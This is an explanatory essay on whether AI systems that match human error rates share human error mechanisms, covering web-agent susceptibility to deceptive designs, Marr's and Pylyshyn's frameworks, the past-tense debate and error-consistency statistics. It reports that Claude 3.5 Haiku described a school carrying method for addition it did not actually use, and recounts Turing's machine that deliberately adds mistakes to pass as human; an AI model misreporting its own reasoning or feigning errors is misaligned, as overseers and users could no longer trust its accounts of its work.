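# Do AI Systems That Match Human Error Rates Share Human Error Mechanisms?

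## What does it mean for an AI system and a person to make the same errors?

Researchers in cognitive science and AI evaluation compare the errors of AI systems and people, partly to learn how the systems work and partly to find out whether a system can replace a person in a test. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 people and five web-browsing AI agents on shopping and booking tasks, using real websites modified to include deceptive designs such as a pre-ticked paid extra. The people avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the best agent, Browser Use running OpenAI's GPT-5, avoided 68.3%.

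The two percentages measure only how often the agent and people went wrong. Two systems can go wrong equally often for unrelated reasons, so the percentages don't show that the agent falls for these designs in the way people do.

The error rate is the share of trials on which a system or a person gives the wrong response. Susceptibility is the rate at which a given trick, bias or misleading design produces an error. In the experiment, susceptibility was 32.5% for the people and 31.7% for the agent. An error mechanism is the chain of internal steps that leads from an input to an error.

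A person and a language model (a neural network that learns to predict text) can give the same wrong answer to an addition problem through different mechanisms. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) traces the difficulty language models have with addition to a shortcut. A model that writes its answer digit by digit from the left has to choose the leading digit before it has written the rest, and the paper found that models judge whether a carry is coming by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so whether they carry into the hundreds depends on the units, which the shortcut leaves out. A model that guesses there is no carry will write 302 instead of 402. A pupil who adds from the right, as schools teach, and forgets the carry from the tens to the hundreds will also write 302.

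### Five grades of match

"The same errors" can mean at least five things. Suppose a pupil and a language model do the same 100 sums, half adding two numbers and half adding four.

| What matches | Example |
|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Each gets 20 of the 100 sums wrong. |
| Error profile, meaning how the error rate varies across types of task | Both miss 2 of the 50 short sums and 18 of the 50 long ones. |
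| Items failed | The 20 sums that the pupil misses are the 20 that the model misses. |
| Response to a changed situation | Both make half as many errors once they write down each carried digit. |
| Internal steps | Both add column by column from the right, and both lose the carried digit. |

A match in one row does not guarantee a match in the next. The pupil and the model can have the same overall error rate but very different profiles. For example, the pupil might miss ten sums of each kind while the model misses no short sums and 20 long ones. Even if their profiles match, they may fail on different sums. If both miss 2 short sums and 18 long ones, but their failures are otherwise unrelated, only six or seven of their 20 failed sums will be the same by chance.

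Even full agreement on the items covers only the items in the test. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. When the right answer was 30, the model was correct 97% of the time. When it was 29, accuracy fell to 17%, presumably because the number 30 is much more common in written text. A person who counts letters one at a time has no comparable reason to stumble at 29. A test made up entirely of 30-letter lists would therefore show GPT-4 and a careful person in close agreement, and removing one letter from each list would pull them apart. (GPT-4 dates from 2023. The figures illustrate the kind of change that can expose a difference, and they are no guide to how well current models count.)

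Sometimes an AI system's errors still match people's when the task changes. Ku and colleagues also discuss vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. These models easily find an object that a single feature sets apart, but when the target is defined by a combination of features, such as the one red square among blue squares and red circles, their accuracy drops as the number of other objects grows. People show the same contrast. Ku and colleagues take this as a sign that both process several objects at once and that shared features interfere with one another. This pattern is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than equal error rates are, because a coincidence would have to persist across each new arrangement of objects.

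Matching errors are still behavioural evidence. Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, points to "mimicry" theorems, which show that models with opposed mechanisms, such as serial and parallel processing, can produce identical performance. Cognitive scientists therefore distinguish weak equivalence, where two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, where they also use the same procedure.

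Meeting a higher grade doesn't guarantee meeting the lower ones. Two pupils may use the same method and lose carries in the same way, but one may do it three times as often because she is tired. A comparison of error rates alone can therefore neither prove nor rule out a shared mechanism.

### What counts as the same mechanism

A brain and a computer chip have almost no physical parts in common, so if sharing a mechanism required sharing parts, no AI system could share one with a person. The usual solution comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that any information-processing system needs to be explained at three levels.

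Marr's example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what problem the machine solves and why that problem is the right one. A register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. Together, those conditions define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the machine represents numbers and what procedure it applies to them, such as adding decimal digits from the right with a carry. The level of implementation covers the physical machinery. Marr observes that a child who adds from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register on entirely different hardware.

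"Same mechanism" here means the same procedure, in the sense of Marr's algorithmic level. Two systems can share a procedure without sharing hardware, and can solve the same problem without sharing a procedure. Errors are most informative at this level because, as Marr wrote, "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when they reach their limits or lack critical information. For example, Marr and Tomaso Poggio developed two algorithms for the problem of how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Evidence mainly from perception experiments persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm rather than the first.

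A language model can add correctly using a different procedure from the one people learn at school. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, examines the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while a parallel path worked out the last digit exactly, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic some other way. A model's description of its steps is therefore poor evidence that it took them.

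Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using what they call the "Clock" algorithm. This need not conflict with the one-digit lookahead or with Anthropic's parallel paths, because the three studies examined different models and described them at different levels of detail. The lookahead study gives a rule for carries, Anthropic's describes how the work is split between paths, and Kantamneni and Tegmark's describes the geometry of the numbers.

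Any claim about a shared mechanism therefore has to specify a level of detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku and some people doing mental arithmetic might both work out the last digit separately, for example, but not both rotate numbers on a helix. Choosing the level is harder with neural networks because, as Ku and colleagues note, the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in them. Nobody wrote the procedure down in advance, so researchers have to reconstruct it from the activity of the units that carry it out.

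### How language models and computer-use agents work

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed a neural network (layers of simple units with adjustable connections) a very large amount of text and have it predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the connections. The resulting base model continues a text in the manner of the texts it learned from. People wrote much of that material, and it contains their mistakes.

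Post-training then turns the base model into one that follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, lists the main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, as judged by human preferences or, for mathematics and code, by whether the answer is correct. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Predicting human text may teach a model human mistakes, but it can also produce mistakes that people don't make, such as the collapse at 29 letters. Rewarding correct answers may remove either kind of mistake, so a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

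A computer-use agent is a language model connected to software that lets it operate a browser or a whole computer. The model receives a description of the current screen and chooses an action, such as clicking at given coordinates, scrolling or typing. The software carries out the action and returns the new screen, and the loop repeats. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Computer use tool* describes this kind of setup, with screenshots as input and mouse and keyboard control as output.

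*OSWorld-Human* (2025), a study of agents' efficiency, explains that the model's input varies from agent to agent. Some agents get a screenshot. Others get an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, boxes and text on the page with their names, roles and values, including elements that are out of sight. Still others get a screenshot with a numbered mark over each clickable element.

According to *Probe to Act* (2026), agents that read a page's code are efficient on clean pages but unreliable when what they need is defined by its appearance or missing from the code, while agents that work from pixels keep the appearance but lose the structure. Developers have not settled on one approach. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents across several operating systems, uses only screenshots in its main experiments because they are available everywhere, and notes a recent trend in that direction.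 Anthropic has meanwhile added a browser tool that reads the page's structure alongside the screenshot, according to its *Build production agents with computer use*.

A shopper sees only the visible part of the page. An agent that reads the page's code may detect a ticked box that the shopper would have to scroll down to find, but miss a warning that appears only in an image. The GPT-5 agent that came close to the human figure in *SusBench* received both a screenshot and a list of page elements, so it and the participants were working from different information.

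### Why equal rates matter in practice

People already cite equal error rates as a reason to test products on agents. Guo and colleagues conclude that agents can currently "serve as a useful proxy" for people like their participants, who were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers. Agents are attractive for this because testing manipulative designs on people can be unethical, and because an agent can work through a site's pages at a scale no panel of volunteers could match. Guo and colleagues suggest that designers could use agents to catch manipulative designs before release, and that auditors could use them to search live websites. They also warn that agents lack the emotions, fatigue and wandering attention of real users, and that anyone who uses data from agents should check it against data from people.

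How closely an agent's errors must match people's in such a test depends on what the test is for. An auditor who wants a list of suspicious pages for a human to inspect can use an agent that fails for different reasons than people do, provided that it fails on roughly the same pages. A designer who wants to know whether a repair works needs a closer match, because a repair changes the page, and agreement on the old page may not carry over to the new one. Suppose that customers and an agent miss a delivery fee equally often, the customers because the print is small and the agent because the fee is missing from its list of page elements. If the designer adds the fee to the page's code but leaves the print small, the agent will catch the fee every time and the page will pass the test, but customers will still miss it.

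## Why does the same behaviour not prove the same process?

Suppose two people each sort a shuffled set of numbered cards. One uses insertion sort, picking up the cards in turn and slotting each into its place among those already sorted. The other uses selection sort, repeatedly finding the lowest unsorted card and adding it to the end of a new row. Both finish with the same row, so an observer who sees only the shuffled cards and the finished row can't tell which method produced it.

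The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn worked out what it would take to tell such methods apart in the human mind. The two card-sorters are only weakly equivalent, because they share only their output. Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* (2022) explains that Pylyshyn required strongly equivalent systems to share both a procedure and the functional architecture, his term for the basic operations that make up the procedure.

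Two early chat programs show that weak equivalence, or matching behaviour alone, is little evidence of a shared process. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by fitting parts of the user's sentences into ready-made templates. Weizenbaum did not intend it to understand language, yet some users were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. PARRY imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Its makers built it as a model of paranoia, with running scores for fear, anger and mistrust, and in 1972 psychiatrists could not reliably tell its conversations from those of real patients. But this result could not show that paranoia works through such scores, since ELIZA's templates had also passed for a person. Psychologists who test whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs now similarly distinguish matching behaviour from matching computation.

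A machine can imitate human mistakes without sharing their cause. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its accuracy at arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed to pass as human would "deliberately introduce mistakes". Such a machine could match a person's error rate exactly, and could even make mistakes only on the sums that people find hard, without ever losing track of a carry as a person might.

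Turing's second example compares two machines. A differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine, gives slightly inexact answers. A digital computer asked for the value of π could imitate the analyser by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55% chance of 3.14 and smaller chances of the others. The two machines' errors would have much the same spread, although the analyser's would come from its physical workings and the computer's from a random choice.

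### Pylyshyn's three kinds of evidence

Besides producing an answer, a procedure takes time, passes through intermediate stages and breaks down in particular ways. Pylyshyn identified three corresponding kinds of evidence for testing strong equivalence: relative complexity, intermediate states and errors.

Relative complexity concerns which problems are harder for a system. If ten cards are already in order, insertion sort needs only nine comparisons, because each new card goes straight on the end. Selection sort needs 45 whatever the order, because it searches all the remaining cards each time. A sorter who speeds up when the cards are nearly in order is therefore more likely to be using insertion sort.

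In the 1960s the psychologist Saul Sternberg used the same reasoning on memory. Participants memorised a short list of digits and then said whether a further digit had been on it. They took longer when the list was longer. If people stopped searching once they found the digit, they would check only about half the list on average before answering "yes", so their "yes" times should rise half as steeply with list length as their "no" times. The two rose equally steeply, and Sternberg concluded that people check the whole list even after finding the digit. The two kinds of search give identical answers and differ only in their timing. His conclusion is not certain, because some models that check all the digits at once can produce the same times, an example of the mimicry that Varma describes.

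Error profiles are also evidence of relative complexity, since they show which types of problem are harder. Dawson trained perceptrons, very simple neural networks, to estimate the chance of a reward from combinations of cues. The networks did worst when the presence of exactly one of two cues signalled a low chance of reward. People were also less accurate where the networks did badly, and Dawson proposed the perceptron as a plausible model of how people learn probabilities. A different network that did badly on the same problems would fit those results equally well.

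Intermediate states are the stages between the problem and the answer. Suppose the cards begin in the order 5 2 6 1 4 3, and both sorters stop after placing three. Insertion sort will have produced 2 5 6, and selection sort 1 2 3. Human thought is harder to interrupt and inspect, so Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked people to think aloud. One participant worked on the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit and D is 5. Newell and Simon used the recording to map 238 steps in what the participant knew about the puzzle. They then wrote a program with 14 rules that reproduced about 80% of that path. A match that long is unlikely to be an accident, but they had derived the rules from the same recording that the program had to reproduce.

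Researchers who rely on thinking aloud also assume that people can observe their own thinking. The philosopher David Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* (1993) discusses experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that cast doubt on this. People who had only read about an experiment predicted the same thought processes that its participants reported, which suggests that the participants were also guessing at plausible causes. K. Anders Ericsson and Simon replied that the criticism does not apply to problems that people work through deliberately. Even if they are right, a person who reports "I carried the 1" leaves out the smaller operations within that step. Language models raise a similar problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method for a sum that it had worked out in another way.

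### When errors revealed a process

Pylyshyn's remaining kind of evidence is errors. If the two card-sorters run out of time after three cards and leave the rest as they lie, insertion sort gives 2 5 6 1 4 3 and selection sort gives 1 2 3 5 6 4. Both rows are wrong, but the order of the cards in each shows which method produced it.

In 1964 the psychologist R. Conrad showed people a series of consonants and asked them to write the letters down from memory. When they made a mistake, they tended to write a letter that sounded like the right one, such as V for B. People who heard single letters spoken through noise tended to mix up the same pairs. Conrad concluded that people hold letters in short-term memory in a form based on sound, even when they have read the letters rather than heard them.

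This inference from matching errors was a good one because the main alternative predicted different errors. A memory that stored the shapes of letters should confuse E with F more than B with V. People do make such errors earlier, in the very brief visual memory that follows a glimpse. Dawson and Richard Harshman found that people mistake E for F more often than F for E, as expected if the visual system builds up a letter from its strokes and sometimes misses one. Which letters people confuse therefore depends on which process fails.

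Later work supported and refined Conrad's conclusion. Alan Baddeley found that similar-sounding words also interfere with one another in short-term memory, even when people read them, while words with similar meanings interfere far less. Conrad could not tell from the errors he observed whether people remember letters by sound or by speech movements, because letters that sound alike are usually also pronounced alike. Researchers then had people repeat an irrelevant word aloud while reading the letters. Similar-sounding letters became little harder to remember than other letters, which suggests that silent speech is involved.

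### When matching errors misled: the past-tense debate

Children learning English often say "went" at first, then say "goed", and later return to "went". Many linguists explained this by supposing that children learn the rule "add -ed" and apply it too widely until they have firmly learned the exceptions.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a neural network that went through the same stages as children. The network received the sounds of a verb and learned to produce the sounds of its past tense by adjusting the connections between its input and output units. It contained no stated rule and no separate list of exceptions. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that children may not need a rule either.

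In a 1988 critique, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince traced the network's "goed" stage to the order in which it was trained on verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland had begun with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 more, of which 334 were regular, so the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80%. The network began to add -ed to irregular verbs just after the jump. Pinker and Prince argued that children experience no such jump when they begin to say "goed". The network also made errors unlike children's, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

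Both sides then tested the explanation. In 1992 Gary Marcus, Pinker and colleagues analysed the recorded speech of 83 children. Errors such as "goed" were much rarer than many accounts had assumed, with a median of about 2.5% of irregular past-tense forms, and their rate did not follow the share of regular verbs in the parents' speech. This counted against Rumelhart and McClelland's account of why the errors begin. But in the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman showed that a network could learn some irregular verbs, start to over-regularise them and recover without such an abrupt change in its training. The original result had depended on its training schedule, but neural networks can make the error without that schedule.

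The dispute continued with more capable networks. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell reported that a modern network learned almost all of its training verbs and that its past tenses for made-up verbs resembled people's. In 2019 Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater retrained the same kind of network from different random starting points. The resemblance varied widely between runs, so a single close match had partly reflected a favourable starting point. The combined results also fitted the human data less well than an older rule-based model did.

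In 2025 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, turn made-up adjectives into nouns ending in -ity or -ness. They compared its choices with those of two simpler models, one that applied rules and one that worked by analogy with known words. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well for adjectives that follow a regular pattern, but the analogy model did much better on adjectives whose pattern varies. Testing only regular adjectives would not have revealed this difference. The finding may not carry over to current models, which are far larger.

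### From a match to a shared cause

The step from matching behaviour to a shared process has a logical form, which Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out for research that uses neural networks to model the brain. They find that researchers often reason, openly or by implication, as follows:

- If a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what people do.
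- This model's results correlate with human data.
- Therefore this model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that look alike and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip. Someone who inferred the mechanism from the matching display could wrongly conclude that the digital clock needs winding.

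Researchers can defend the premise that if a model does what people do, its results should correlate with human data. It does not follow that a model whose results correlate with human data does what people do. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. Someone would make the same mistake by concluding from a wet street that it had rained, when a street-cleaning lorry could have wet it.

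Guest and Martin also point to an inconsistency in how researchers treat failures. A tiny change to a photograph, invisible to people, can make a neural network label a panda as a gibbon. If matching people proved that a model was human-like, and a human-like model would not be fooled by such images, researchers would have to conclude that the network had never matched people. Instead, they usually decide that the similarity is limited, or that the network needs a different design or training. That is sensible, but it means accepting that the network could match people and still differ greatly from them.

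A match in behaviour can still be evidence of a shared process. Scientists rarely have deductive proof, and inference to the best explanation has the same form as affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin accept such inferences where background knowledge supports them. They use an example from the philosopher John Norton. The melting point of one sample of a chemical element is a good guide to that of other samples of the same element, because chemists know that they are alike, but one piece of wax is a poor guide to other waxes, which differ in composition. Likewise, an inference from a model to people needs some reason to think that the two are alike in the relevant respect.

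Bayes' theorem gives a way to state how much a match should count:

odds of a shared process after the match = odds before the match × (probability of the match given a shared process ÷ probability of the match given different processes)

Suppose, using invented figures, that two systems have a 10% chance of sharing a process, or odds of 1 to 9. Equal error rates might appear in 60% of comparisons between systems that share a process and 20% of comparisons between systems that don't. Finding equal error rates then triples the odds to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If a more detailed match were still 60% likely with a shared process but only 1% likely with different ones, finding it would raise the odds to 60 to 9, or about 87%. Researchers therefore look for agreement that systems with different processes would seldom reach, for example by measuring error consistency, which discounts the shared failures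 expected by chance.

The same calculation explains why Conrad's evidence was stronger than the evidence from the past-tense network. A memory for shapes was unlikely to produce confusions based on sound, whereas many kinds of learner will say "goed" if they meet enough regular verbs. A match is even weaker evidence when the modeller can choose the training schedule, the starting point and the measure of success, because they can often find a combination that fits. Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) calls this the "degrees of freedom" problem and argues that researchers must validate a model's basic operations and procedure independently of the results it is supposed to explain.

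### Can behaviour ever settle the question?

Some critics have argued that no amount of behavioural evidence can establish which process produced a behaviour. This dispute began with research on mental images. Stephen Kosslyn asked people to memorise a map, picture it and move their attention from one place to another. They took longer when the places were further apart. Kosslyn proposed that this was because a mental image is laid out in space, as a picture is. Pylyshyn argued that people store such information in a form closer to a set of statements.

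John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour could not show whether the mind stores information as pictures or as statements. For any theory in which the mind stores a picture and performs an operation on it, there is a rival theory in which the mind stores statements, converts them into the corresponding picture, performs the same operation and converts the result back. If the conversion loses no information, the two theories predict the same answers to every question. Anderson concluded that psychologists could not establish which form the mind uses without decisive physiological evidence, although they might still prefer the simpler or more efficient theory.

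Pylyshyn replied in 1979 that Anderson's construction guarantees only weak equivalence. The rival performs extra conversions, so it should generally take a different amount of time and pass through different states. A theorist can remove the difference by assuming that the conversions are instantaneous, or that the mind has a special basic operation that does all three steps at once, but either assumption needs its own evidence. The remaining problem is that more than one theory can fit a finite set of data, which is also true in physics and chemistry.

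Pylyshyn also proposed a behavioural test for basic operations. A fixed part of the mind's machinery should work the same way whatever a person believes or wants, a property he called cognitive impenetrability. *What Is Cognitive Psychology?* describes how Liam Bannon applied the test to Kosslyn's map task. Bannon suspected that people took longer over greater distances because the instructions told them to press a button "when they arrived". When he asked them only for the compass direction from the first place to the second, the effect of distance disappeared. The finding counts against the view that distance must slow people down whenever they consult a mental map. It doesn't prove that they store the map as statements, since people no longer told to travel across the image may have answered without scanning it.

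Buller defends a more demanding version of the sceptical case, using two imaginary programs borrowed from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. One takes a number *n* and computes (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. The other computes the same product but adds (2*n* − *n*) instead of *n*. Both turn 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126, and they agree on every other number, but they go through different steps. Buller argues that none of Pylyshyn's evidence can separate theories related in this way. Errors cannot separate them because a complete theory of human arithmetic has to produce people's wrong answers as well as their right ones, so all the remaining theories already make the same errors. Spoken reports cannot separate them either, because they do not describe the elementary steps.

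Response times alone cannot show which steps people use to solve a problem. Suppose problem A takes more steps than problem B on one theory and fewer on a rival theory, and people are slower on A. The rival theory could still be right if the brain carries out the steps for A more slowly, since a theory of the steps does not specify how long each one lasts. To rule this out, psychologists would need to know which kinds of brain event carry out which steps, and how long those events take. Buller concludes that psychologists can confirm theories about mental procedures only alongside research on the brain.

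The argument is sound for theories that agree on all behaviour, but Buller concedes in a note that such theories never compete in practice. When the psychologist Myra Smith raised this objection, he replied that his concern was the logic of confirmation. Actual rivals differ in some of their predictions, so behavioural evidence can eliminate some of them. Brain evidence also has limits. Guest and Martin stress that recordings of brain activity are more data for a theory to explain and do not by themselves amount to a mechanism.

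Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, can take Smith's objection further. On their view, a match over a wide enough range of behaviour is strong evidence of a shared process, because each new kind of test rules out some alternatives. For example, a program that simply repeats its input matches Flanagan's programs on the numbers 1 to 5, but given 6, it returns 6 and they return 126. Turing made a similar case for the oral examination, in which follow-up questions reveal whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion".

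Testing a system on a wide range of problems can rule out memorised answers. A computer could store the answers to all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. But there are about 8 × 10³⁹ sums of two twenty-digit numbers, far more than any machine could store, so a system that gets a random sample of them right must have a general procedure for adding. A pupil adding column by column and a chip adding in binary would both pass, so the test does not show which procedure the system uses.

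In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that even unlimited conversation would not prove that a system is intelligent. He notes that a system may pass a test by accident, so a pass is not conclusive evidence even of a lasting ability to pass. He also imagines a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length. Its answers would seem intelligent, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote them. The machine is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence is nothing more than intelligent behaviour. It is a much weaker objection to treating behaviour as evidence of intelligence, because there are too many possible conversations for such a machine to be built.

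The range of tests matters more than their number. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he challenged anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Thousands more replies might not have helped an observer work out the rule. By contrast, timing the card-sorters once on cards that are already in order would do more to distinguish their two methods than examining any number of finished rows.

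## How can agreement be measured beyond the error rate?

Two systems whose errors are unrelated will still share some failures by chance, like the six or seven sums that the pupil and the language model both got wrong. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), measures how far two systems' agreement exceeds that chance level. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare people with neural networks. They adapted it from a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960 to measure how well two people agree when sorting the same material into categories.

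### Calculating error consistency

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 200 questions and each gets 65 wrong, an error rate of 32.5%. Both are wrong on 45 questions, only A is wrong on 20, only B is wrong on another 20, and both are right on the remaining 115.

The observed overlap, c_obs, is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Here that is 45 + 115 = 160 of the 200 questions, so c_obs is 0.8.

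An overlap of 80% sounds high, but much of it would arise even if the errors were unrelated. If the systems' accuracies are p1 and p2, chance alone would make both right on a share p1·p2 of the items and both wrong on a share (1 − p1)(1 − p2). The overlap expected by chance is the sum:

c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Both accuracies are 0.675, so c_exp is 0.675 × 0.675 + 0.325 × 0.325, or 0.561. Error consistency is the overlap beyond chance, divided by the most overlap beyond chance that there could be:

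κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For A and B this gives 0.239 / 0.439, or about 0.54. A κ of 1 means that two systems succeed and fail on the same items. A κ of 0 means that they agree only as often as expected by chance, and a κ below 0 means that they tend to fail on different items. The table shows how κ changes with the number of shared failures when both systems have an error rate of 32.5%.

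| Shared failures | Items with the same result | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.35 | −0.48 |
| 21 | 112 | 0.56 | about 0 |
| 45 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 65 | 200 | 1.00 | 1 |

The lowest possible κ here is −0.48, because two systems that each get 135 of 200 questions right must both be right on at least 70. κ can reach −1 only when each system gets exactly half the questions right and the two are never both right or both wrong on the same question.

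Correcting for chance matters most when both systems are very accurate. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two systems with 95% accuracy will have the same result on at least 90% of items even if they share no errors. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so κ is slightly negative when they share no errors.

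In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give κ a more concrete interpretation. If B copies A's result on a random share of the items and answers the rest independently, with the same accuracy as A, κ equals the share that B copies. A κ of 0.54 is the agreement that would result if B copied A on 54% of the items.

Geirhos and colleagues (2020) describe consistent errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy, because different methods can produce the same output, as with the two card-sorters. Shared failures may also occur because some items, such as badly blurred photographs, are hard for anyone.

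Systems that share a mechanism do not always make consistent errors. If two pupils add in the same way and each forgets one carry in ten at random, their mistakes will mostly fall on different sums, and κ will be close to 0 even though they share a procedure and a weakness. A low κ therefore counts against a shared mechanism only when the errors are repeatable, meaning that the same kind of system tends to fail on the same items.

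### Image recognition from 2020 to 2025

The 2020 study compared people with sixteen convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by scanning them with small filters. All sixteen had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Two other people had classified ordinary photographs.

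The networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Agreement between networks and people was close to chance on the cue-conflict images and the line drawings. On the cue-conflict images, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It was no higher, at 0.066, between a person and CORnet-S, which its developers had designed to resemble the primate visual system and had called the best current model of it. The κ between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 was 0.711. Silhouettes were an exception, because the networks that were better at recognising ordinary photographs also made more human-like errors on them.

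Part of the gap between people and networks came from their different error rates. If one system is much more accurate than the other, it must succeed on many items that the other fails, which limits κ. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that when two accuracies differ by *d*, κ can be at most (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). For a difference of 30 percentage points, the limit is 0.45. They reanalysed responses to the line drawings and found that κ was low where the difference in accuracy was large.

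Qian and colleagues also question the high agreement between networks. The networks had learned to choose among 1,000 narrow categories, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities to get an answer from 16 broad ones. Qian and colleagues argue that this step biased the networks towards the same broad categories, which led to shared mistakes. When they instead used a classifier fitted to the broad categories, agreement fell.

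Networks and brains still differ when these criticisms are taken into account. Qian and colleagues developed a measure that avoids both problems by comparing how strongly each system favours one category over another on each image, rather than whether its final answer is right. They applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images. The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57, while the average correlation between 43 networks and the monkeys was 0.29. The networks that were most accurate on ImageNet tended to resemble the monkeys least.

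Image models had become much more accurate by 2021, when Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. On five sets, including silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images, the more accurate models' errors were also more human-like. People had an advantage on those sets, so this improvement is partly expected, because the maximum possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people. On the other 12 sets, the models were already more accurate than people, and further gains in accuracy did not make their errors more human-like. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images paired with text, came closest to people overall.

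*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with six new distortions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. The best of the 58 models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers on most distortions, but κ between models and people ranged only from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models reached superhuman accuracy by using cues that people do not use, probably including the image background.

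### How precise are the scores?

A κ calculated from a few hundred items is an estimate, and most of these studies reported no margin of error for individual models. Klein and colleagues calculated one by bootstrapping. For systems A and B, this means drawing 200 questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculating κ for the new set. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. If A and B share 45 failures, the interval runs from roughly 0.42 to 0.67, so a third system with a κ of 0.6 would not clearly be a better match than B.

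When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 comparison, every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The data could not show which models were the most human-like, although the gap between people and models as a group remained. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to the brain. One version of CLIP ranked first for error consistency, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

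Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%. Very accurate systems make too few errors to compare. If a test is so easy that one system makes no errors, κ is 0 no matter which errors the other makes, so the two can look unrelated. If neither makes any errors, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### Which wrong answer?

Error consistency (κ) depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two systems with almost the same accuracy, where one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. If both fail on the same pictures, κ is 1, even though the first mistake is much easier to understand than the second.

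Their alternative, misclassification agreement, measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer on the items both get wrong, again correcting for chance. Suppose A and B give the same wrong answer on 36 of their 45 shared failures, and unrelated choices would have matched on 15. Their misclassification agreement is (36 − 15) / (45 − 15), or 0.7. With only 15 matching answers, it would be 0, while κ would still be 0.54. Similarly, two students who keep choosing the same wrong options on a multiple-choice test may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be misleading.

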